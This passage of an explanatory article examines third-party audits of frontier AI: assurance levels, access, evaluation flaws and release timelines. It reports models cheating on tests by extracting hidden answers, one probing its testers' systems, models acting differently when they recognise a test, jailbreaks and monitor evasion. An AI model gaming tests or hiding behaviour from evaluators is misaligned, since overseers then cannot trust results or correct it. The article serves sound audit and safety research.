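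Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the state of the art at the time.

### One claim at two levels

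Take again the developer who claims that at most 1% of harmful requests get past its chatbot's safeguards. After a clean result at AAL-1, an auditor could sign this:

> In a four-week review, we sent 299 harmful requests, drawn from the categories in the developer's policy, to the version of the chatbot that the developer gave us, and none got through. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that more than 1% of such requests get past the safeguards. We relied on the developer's statement that it will release this version with the same filters.

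At AAL-2 the auditor could sign a positive opinion:

> Over five months, we reran a sample of the developer's tests and got matching results. We also sent 628 new requests, and two got past the safeguards. We confirmed that the released chatbot is the one we tested, read the release records and interviewed the staff who wrote the grading rules. In our opinion, at most 1% of harmful requests, as the policy defines them and in the mixture we describe, get past this version's safeguards. We assume that the records we sampled are typical.

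Both test plans have the same 5% false pass rate, so the extra 329 requests are not why the second opinion is stronger. Sending 3,000 requests would give the AAL-1 auditor a more precise estimate of the failure rate of the version they received, but no more reason to think that customers will get that version.

### Mistakes and deliberate deception

Auditors distinguish error, which is unintentional, from fraud. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 to catch some errors but seldom fraud. Both levels rely on sampling, which detects errors much better than fraud. People don't hide mistakes they don't know about, so the traces stay in the logs, where a sample has a fair chance of including them. Someone deceiving the auditor removes the traces from the places the auditor will look.

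Suppose the chatbot's developer submits only its clean test results. An AAL-1 auditor who reads the submission sees nothing wrong. An AAL-2 auditor who compares it with the testing logs will probably notice the missing runs, and Brundage and colleagues list cherry-picked evaluation results among the problems AAL-2 can detect. But if the developer also deletes the logs and tells staff what to say, the AAL-2 auditor could easily miss the omission too.

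Financial audits are far more established than AI audits, yet they have a weak record against fraud. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when it could not account for €1.9 billion. Outside auditors had approved both companies' accounts. Brundage and colleagues mainly conclude from these cases that auditors need to be independent. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $27 million from consulting for Enron and $25 million from auditing it, so it had a large client to lose and sometimes checked arrangements it had helped design. They therefore want auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, avoid depending on any one client for much of their revenue, and keep consulting separate from auditing.

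Auditor independence is not enough, because an honest auditor can still be shown false records. Brundage and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with two possible answers. An audit can state that it does not cover some kinds of deception, or the auditor can get unusually deep access, test much harder, and rely on strong penalties for misrepresentation. Only the first is realistic for AAL-1 and AAL-2. AAL-2 needs that statement as much as AAL-1 does, because Enron's auditors were giving reasonable assurance, the accounting counterpart of AAL-2.

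### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, with white-box access to every model, the authority to examine any system or decision, and continuous access to internal messages about safety and security. Automated monitoring looks for changes in the models' behaviour and for undeclared training runs, and a certificate lapses when something material changes. If the developer loosened a filter the day after the auditor confirmed a claim about it, the monitoring should reveal the change. Several accredited auditors take part, someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. The auditor could then state, for example, that the company's computing records rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

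An AAL-3 finding still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. AAL-4 is for readers who won't accept those assumptions, such as rival governments that have agreed on limits to AI development. Brundage and colleagues take some of its methods from arms control. Independent teams would inspect data centres at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who report hidden computing. An AAL-4 finding would be that the company had kept to the agreed restrictions, after allowing for attempts to evade them.

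The main obstacle is completeness, because the auditor has to show that nobody disabled a safety feature, which takes moments, or carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The auditor also needs the information that the company has most reason to protect. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else about it. These proofs still take too much computation to use on the largest models. Researchers have run evaluations that keep both the model and the tests secret, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

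A simpler way to monitor a company is to put auditors inside it permanently, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear plants. Anthropic proposed something similar for AI companies in September 2026. Embedding auditors would not be enough for AAL-3, which also requires an oversight body and payment from outside the company.

### How much access a finding needs

The levels are based on the assumption that more confidence requires deeper access. Cen and Alur are sceptical of this. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the design of the untrained model, and the trained model itself. Two models can share the first three and still differ in accuracy or fairness, so only evidence from the trained model is certain to describe the system under audit. Querying is the weakest form of access to the trained model, but it protects trade secrets and lets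 auditors use one procedure on many systems. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part. They hold that auditors should have at least query access, and that full access to the training process is often unnecessary.

Their best example is New York's law on hiring tools, which requires an auditor to calculate how often a tool selects people from different groups. With a realistic set of applicants, the auditor can estimate those rates by submitting applications and counting the outcomes. The 1% claim is the same kind of criterion.

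Auditors learn much less from queries about why a system behaves as it does. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emotional reactions such as "angry" five times the weight of a "like", which spread emotional and often misleading posts. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the weighting or drop it. They add that auditors checking privacy, or whether a model has "unlearned" some data, may need to know more about the model.

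Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model have to guess which inputs matter, because there are far too many to try. They can therefore miss disguised requests or a hidden trigger planted in training. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would move the model towards a harmful answer, and use this to build an attack. Researchers developed some of the strongest attacks on the commercial models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on open models and then applying the resulting attacks to the commercial ones. An auditor who can retrain the model can also check whether a dangerous ability remains despite safety training, which a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo.

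Internal access can also support a finding that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might flatter users by matching its answers to their politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect examples where this doesn't happen. An auditor with internal access can test whether the model's internal state reveals the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model has nothing to base the flattery on. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

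The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they concern different criteria. If a criterion limits a rate, an auditor can use queries to pass or fail a system, provided that the requests resemble real use and the system behaves normally under test. For a criterion such as "no wording will make the chatbot write working malicious software", one harmful answer proves a breach, but no number of refusals proves compliance. If the auditor presumes compliance, as Cen and Alur mostly do, queries may be enough to challenge compliance with that criterion. An auditor who presumes non-compliance needs much stronger evidence to pass the system, and Casper and colleagues' methods suit that situation.

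| Criterion | What queries can show | What else a pass requires |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of harmful requests get through | The rate, for the requests sent | Evidence on real use and on which version is released |
| No wording produces working malicious software | A breach | Attacks that use the model's internals, and retraining |
| The developer did not train on certain data | Hints at most | The training data and records |
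| Managers saw the test results before release | Nothing | Records and interviews |

White-box attacks can produce false alarms. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that alter the model's internal state directly, which ordinary customers cannot do. A chatbot might fail under such an attack and still meet a criterion about what customers can obtain. The failure matters more if someone might steal the model, so the criterion should state whether it covers theft.

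Developers object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run white-box tests remotely on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model, or work on site as international nuclear inspectors do. They admit that no one yet knows how to make remote access comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

The fourth criterion in the table concerns people's conduct. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by the journalist Krywko (September 2026), quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He also wants the audit team to include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

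The American aircraft industry offers some support. Boeing employees certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX on behalf of the federal regulator, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Internal surveys found that 39% of these employees felt undue pressure from management. An inspector could hardly have learned this from the certificates. Staff can also explain why the team changed its grading rules a week before release, but interviews cannot replace testing for a criterion like the 1% claim, since the staff don't know the true rate either. Chiodo himself warns that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may become too friendly to criticise it.

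### Weaknesses and rival schemes

Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches" and recommend further policy analysis to define them more precisely. The levels specify typical access and methods but no number of tests or tolerable false pass rate, so one auditor could report at AAL-2 after 60 requests and another after 6,000. Sixty requests would be far too few to support the 1% claim.

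A single label also combines factors that can vary separately, such as access and duration. An auditor might have white-box access to one model for three weeks, or spend a year interviewing staff without seeing any model's internals, and neither audit fits a level neatly. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods. This would help readers judge such cases, and would still be useful if everyone adopted the levels.

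AAL-2 and above also require accredited auditors. In January 2026, accreditation was only a recommendation in the paper that proposed the levels. Under that plan, auditors would earn a basic qualification and then specialist ones in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity, and a body modelled on the American regulator of financial auditors could withdraw their credentials. Several co-authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in demand for auditing.

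The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, had by then published its own standard, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, forbids payment that depends on the results, and covers evaluators' access and their freedom to choose methods. These rules concern how evaluators work and what they disclose, while the levels grade confidence in a finding, so an auditor could follow AEF-1 at any level. Neither scheme had become the accepted measure of a rigorous audit by September 2026, when Krywko reported that no such standard existed.

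## When test results do not carry over to real use

*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) states that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. An auditor can run as many tests as the statistics require, with deep access to the model and its records, and still reach a wrong finding because the tests measured something other than the criterion.

### Scoring attempts that break the rules

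METR measures a model's ability as a "time horizon". It gives the model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

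METR normally scores cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways. If a safety policy required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of 24 hours or more, an auditor would have to determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol is below that limit.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Estimate below 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
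| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | No |

The same runs put the model below the limit under one rule and far above it under the other two. Both intervals include 24 hours, so the finding depends on the auditor's presumption. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would help to tell a 12-hour horizon from a 70-hour one. The right rule for scoring cheating also depends on the criterion. Cheating gives little evidence of whether a model could carry out a long research project, but if the policy is about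 hacking, extracting a hidden file is itself a relevant ability.

An auditor can write down the scoring rule before seeing any results, then close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. If there is no time for reruns, the auditor should publish the result under each rule and decline to state a finding when the rules disagree. METR published all three figures but based its judgement instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, concluding that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That may well be right, but readers of an audit need to know when a conclusion doesn't come from the auditor's own measurement.

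Auditors also have to notice when models cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes using a language model to search for cheating in hacking tests. Every model AISI checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder, a news site, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people review transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, though it expects this may work less well as models improve. Auditors should disclose how they looked for cheating and how many transcripts a person read.

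### Faulty tests

The most extreme case that AISI reported began when a configuration mistake made one task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert, but most faulty tests are much harder to notice.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model 500 problems from public software projects and runs hidden tests on each fix. Three experts had vetted each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that the description didn't require. For example, one set of tests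 called a function by a name that the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. If a safety policy set a limit at 85%, a model could stay under it because of faults in the test, however much it improved.

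Some models can pass the faulty problems anyway because they have seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. In another case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 correctly recalled it from the project's release notes. A score on this benchmark therefore reflects both skill and memory, which are hard to separate afterwards.

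OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of an earlier coding benchmark, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers counted 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with that rate passes about 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of its passes must be on broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, submitted an incomplete fix that the tests were too weak to catch, or copied a solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied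 solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

Whether a faulty test favours the developer depends on the criterion. If a model's hacking ability must stay below some level, tests that reject correct work lead to false passes. If a coding tool must fix at least 80% of bugs correctly, false passes come from tests that accept incomplete work. An auditor should check for the kind of fault that would produce a false pass, which reviewers can easily miss. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient. In the second audit, engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

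The auditor can have specialists review a random sample of the test items, including ones that the model passed, and can write new items that have never been public. The auditor should report how many items the specialists checked, how many were faulty, and whether the developer could have trained on the test items. If nobody reviewed the items, the auditor should note this in the finding, because readers will otherwise assume that a model that failed a test item also failed the task it was meant to measure.

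### Abilities the tester fails to draw out

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it better tools, more time or clearer instructions. A tester who does this badly will underestimate the model's abilities. This is most serious when a criterion limits a dangerous ability, because weak testing then makes a false pass more likely.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures one part of the gap between test results and real use by giving models different budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the most capable models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the figure was about 14 hours. An auditor checking whether a model was below an eight-hour limit could pass it on the smaller budget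 and fail it on the larger one. The difference in results was larger for newer models, so an error that was tolerable for last year's model may not be for this year's.

A test's token budget limits what an auditor can conclude from it. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time it would take a person, from roughly thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. In one of its simulated networks, which would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a criterion concerns hacking that would take a person a week, a test capped at 2.5 million tokens can't support a pass.

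A tester can check whether the token budget was large enough by raising it in steps and plotting the score. If the score has stopped rising, as it did within the usual budget for every model on a set of health questions, more tokens probably won't help. If it is still rising, the reported score is a lower bound. The same applies to the other parts of elicitation. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses, the highest settings and the best available tools. Even then, it treats the result of any single elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

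An auditor cannot prove that a better tester would not have got more out of the model. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and has standardised how its teams run elicitation experiments because methods were inconsistent and hard to transfer between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model that omits the elicitation method applies only to one testing configuration. The auditor should therefore disclose the budget, the tools, whether the safeguards were on, and how scores changed as spending increased. If scores were still rising when the budget ran out, the result can support a finding that the model exceeds the limit, but not that it is below it.

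### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may then behave better than it would with real users, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It can also behave worse, because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences, so test results can be wrong in either direction.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use by showing them 746 records of conversations and computer tasks and asking which kind each was. Each score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. The models were asked directly, so the scores don't measure how often a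 model considers this unprompted, or whether it acts on the answer.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots and give their reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. The two other open models showed a gap in the same direction. Part of the gap may arise because an obviously dangerous scene both looks staged and prompts caution. The study also found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model noted that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give stronger evidence of an effect. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*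 (2025), Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

A chatbot that behaves better when it recognises a test could reverse an audit's finding even if it recognises only some of the test requests. Suppose a chatbot is allowed to let through at most 1% of harmful requests, and it lets through 0.2% when it recognises a test and 3% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's requests as tests, the measured rate will be about 0.76%, which complies, but the rate for real users will be 3%.

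In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce published a study of a related ability, which it calls user awareness. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, split equally among well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models had to predict how they would act in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests. They completed about 100 items per task for each identity.

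The average effects were small. With the well-known AI figures, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. They also graded 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Refusals of borderline requests didn't change on average, though some individuals got noticeably different treatment. In a further test of one prominent name on 24 models from six families, 22 became less confident, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

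Most audits could tolerate shifts of that size, and the study measured answers to fixed prompts, not performance in critical tasks. However, the reasoning text seldom showed what was happening, which is worrying for auditors. In the main runs, the models mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and the possibility that they were being tested in 1.5%. Older models mentioned these far more often. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

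A developer can compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and in ordinary use. The company behind the Beam model did this and found similar rates, except on its tests of attempts to break the safeguards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. Auditors can also make tests more realistic. In the research described in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), testers remove identifying details from real conversations and have the model write new replies within them. The model's rate of test awareness was then close to the rate in real traffic. But such conversations only contain what people have already asked. Steinhardt similarly objects that checking random samples of real use doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems.

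Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access so that they can try to suppress a model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why clean results will become harder to interpret without that access. METR took some reassurance from the model's fairly open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. It added that a future model with much less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection, and that traditional testing before release can't rule this out.

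An auditor without white-box access should report how realistic the tests were and, if the developer will share the figures, how often the model mentioned being tested, both during the tests and in real use. The auditor should limit the finding to behaviour under test. An accurate finding might read, "We found no harmful answers in our tests, and we could not establish whether the model behaves the same way with users."

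### Auditing the wrong thing

An auditor can assess one system accurately and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, treating a part as enough to judge the whole. They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis. Auditors often lack the access this requires. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems.

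Brundage and colleagues call the first kind portfolio blindness. A developer usually has many models and versions, and the best-known one is often the safest. For example, the public chatbot may let through 0.6% of harmful requests while a version for business customers lets through 5%, or an internal tool may have much broader permissions. The auditor can ask for a list of every model and system in use, check it against the company's computing records, and test the riskiest. If the company won't supply a list, the report should name the system examined and state that the finding doesn't extend to the others.

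Configuration drift happens when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. The developer might relax a filter, connect the chatbot to a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. Any of these can alter the share of harmful requests that get through. Before testing, the auditor can record the settings and compare them with those of the live service. Someone also has to watch for later changes, because they can make the finding out of date. An auditor who saw only a test copy should say so and list the settings on which the finding depends.

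Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A chatbot might refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but contribute to the same harm when other software calls it hundreds of times during a long task. Conversely, strong outside controls can make a worrying model safe enough to use. Testing the model alone can therefore produce either a false pass or a false alarm. The auditor can test the assembled system on complete tasks and judge the outcome of each task instead of each answer, but this makes results noisier. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that each step from model to system to several interacting systems adds sources of variation. The auditor will therefore need more runs and will have to disclose which combinations nobody tested.

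The last of the four concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but its stored models badly. Someone who steals a model can run it without the filters, so a 0.6% failure rate on the public service would not apply to that person. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. A chatbot specialist probably cannot judge a company's data-centre security, so the audit team needs security experts who can inspect where the company trains and stores its models. Without them, the auditor can still report on the 1% claim if the report limits the finding to use through the developer's own service and states that nobody examined the risk of theft.

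## Whether findings can be ready before release

Closing loopholes in a test, rerunning the affected tasks and checking the test items all take time, and developers release new models quickly. OpenAI released flagship models on 5 March, 23 April, 9 July and 3 September 2026, at intervals of 49, 77 and 56 days. It gave a limited number of trusted organisations access to the July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June. Counting from that date makes the last two intervals 64 and 69 days.

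An auditor who started a five-month audit on the day of the March release would have finished in August, after OpenAI had released two newer flagships. Most AAL-2 audits would have this problem, while an AAL-1 audit of a few weeks would fit between two releases. But the developer is still working on the next model for much of that interval, and nobody can test the version customers will get until it exists. An audit's length also depends on the task. A pilot by Apollo Research inside an AI company took four months, while a review of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, took six days.

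### How long outside evaluators get

Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Fourteen calendar days contain ten business days, half the AEF-1 figure. Reports of shortened testing date back to 2025, and Kasten expects the problem to get worse.

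Britain's AISI also ran short of time with Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's tests of abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. In one test, which set a rule for what the model's written reasoning could contain, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent working through long tasks with tools, so it knew less about how the model would evade monitors in practice. It made no claim about how well people could monitor Astra overall. An auditor who runs out of time should likewise limit the finding to the tests they completed.

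A short window makes it particularly hard to pass a system. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works against the safeguards across many requests. According to Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026), OpenAI then said that it had addressed the problem, and that its external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. AISI could not run the second round of tests needed to verify that version. Hashim concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards work. OpenAI did cite outside testers, but they took part in its own campaign, so they are a weaker check than AISI would have been.

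Short windows have causes other than the release schedule. On 7 August, 27 days before Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking under its safety framework. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks to strengthen and test its protections, yet SecureBio got four business days. OpenAI may not have had a version close enough to the final one to share for most of that time, so the delay doesn't prove that a longer window was possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they must be.

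### Which step takes longest

An audit before release involves at least six steps, and the auditor can do some of them before the final model exists.

| Step | What determines its length | Work possible before the final model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and access | Negotiation over confidentiality, payment and versions | All of it |
| Adapting tools | How much the interface has changed since the last model | Most of it, on an earlier version |
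| Running tests | Computing power and the length of each task | Rehearsals only |
| Human review | The number of runs and the minutes spent on each | Training reviewers and checking graders |
| Company comment | How quickly the developer's staff respond | Comments on the methods |
| Report | The number of findings and disputes | The scope and methods |

An evaluator and a developer can take a long time to negotiate their first contract, but later ones can take much less because they can reuse the terms. SecureBio's published conditions are an example of what the parties have to settle. Besides following AEF-1's rules on payment and methods, SecureBio asks for model versions as close as possible to the one planned for release and for versions without safety filters.

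Adapting tools is harder to predict. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the model with Codex, OpenAI's coding software. AISI had more trouble with Astra because the interface it used did not consistently return summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. An auditor who discovers such a problem on the first of four days has little time to fix it, so developers should let auditors try the interface beforehand.

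More computers can shorten the testing itself, at least for short requests. All 299 requests in a test of the 1% claim can run at the same time. More computers help less with a long task, because the model has to finish one step before starting the next.

Human review is much harder to speed up. Assume that a reviewer needs 15 minutes per run, where a run is one request or task and everything the model did in response. The actual time varies widely, because a reviewer can read a plain refusal in seconds but may need hours for a long hacking task. At 15 minutes each, the 299 clean runs that support a 1% limit take about 75 hours to read, so three reviewers could finish in four eight-hour days, or one reviewer in 20 business days. The 2,995 clean runs for a 0.1% limit take about 749 hours, or 19 person-weeks, and would need 24 reviewers to finish in four days or five to finish in 20.

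Automated screening can save most of this work. Suppose a second model reads every run, flags 90% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones, and people check only the flagged runs. Because the screen misses a tenth of the failures, the auditor needs about 3,328 runs instead of 2,995 to support the 0.1% limit, but people would read only about 166 of them, in about 42 hours. This result depends heavily on the 90% catch rate being right. If the screen catches only half of the harmful answers, the same runs with no confirmed failures support a limit of only about 0.18%. The auditor should therefore measure the catch rate on labelled examples before the testing window opens. Even then, a new model may fail in ways that the examples don't include.

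Qualified reviewers are also scarce. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that few experts combine deep subject knowledge with skill at drawing out a model's abilities. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. An auditor could therefore hardly hire 24 suitable reviewers for four days.

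The company's review can also delay a report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. SecureBio shows its drafts to developers so that they can identify confidential business information, but doesn't let them remove unfavourable results. These steps need not delay the release decision, because management needs only the finding to make it. The auditor can give the board a signed finding first and publish the report after the review. Customers would then get the finding later than the board, and might start using the model without it.

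When an auditor checks compliance with a limit on a rare failure, human review is the bottleneck unless the auditor has a reliable automated screen. If the developer keeps repairing the safeguards being audited, the bottleneck is the last round of testing, which can't start until the repairs stop.

### What auditors can do before the final model exists

The auditor and the developer can agree months ahead on the scoring rules, the number of failures allowed, and how to interpret unclear parts of a claim, such as whether twenty rephrasings count as one request. The developer then can't argue for a convenient definition after seeing the results.

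The auditor can also review the developer's own test methods. The Frontier Model Forum considers this most valuable early, while the developer can still change the tests. A reviewer might notice that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving instead of the ability to attack real systems, or that it assumes all users are equally skilled. A review of the plan won't reveal bugs that appear only when a test runs, so it can't replace rerunning some of the tests.

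For procedures that seldom change, the auditor can examine the previous release and then ask what is different. For example, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier pilot study of risks inside AI companies. This saves the auditor from starting over, but the auditor should still check a few of the supposedly unchanged answers, because "no change" is a claim by the developer.

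The auditor can also test checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several checkpoints and gives detailed results for the one described to SecureBio as representative of the launch version. Apollo Research wants to go further and examine the training run itself. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes three kinds of work:

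- In a checkpoint evaluation, the developer runs the evaluator's tests on its checkpoints and returns the results, or lets the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. The second arrangement is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on odd answers.
- A data inspection covers the examples, practice tasks and reward signals that the developer trained the model on. A pilot could examine only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or use an old training run whose secrets matter less.
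- In a process review, the developer records each change it made during training and what prompted it, and shares the log with the evaluator.

None of this has to delay a release, because the evaluators work while the developer trains the model.

A good result on a checkpoint does not automatically apply to the final model. If a late checkpoint never fails, showing that the final model's failure rate is at most half a percentage point higher takes 598 tests of the final model without a failure. That is twice as many as testing it directly against the 1% limit, so for a simple rate, testing for changes does not reduce the number of tests. Checkpoints still save time, because the auditor can use them to debug the tools, remove broken test items, check the automated screen and find the categories where the model is weakest.

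Safeguards are the hardest to test early, because developers may adjust filters until the last moment. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities with the biological filters off, so those tests could not measure refusal rates. It assessed the safeguards only after the limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests (the best models refuse over 90%) and answered 99% of safe ones.

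A staged release gives the auditor some time with the finished system while it has few users. GPT-5.6's general release came 13 days after its limited release, and OpenAI described the evaluation period before general availability as its most extensive yet. Thirteen days is less than half of the four weeks (20 business days) that are necessary in many cases, according to AEF-1. It would be enough time for 299 chatbot requests, but probably not for long agent tasks followed by repairs and a second round of testing.

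### Findings with conditions and an expiry date

A finding that is ready on release day can be out of date soon afterwards. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may take only days or weeks. They want every finding, not just an AAL-3 certificate, to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For the chatbot, a finding of this kind could read:

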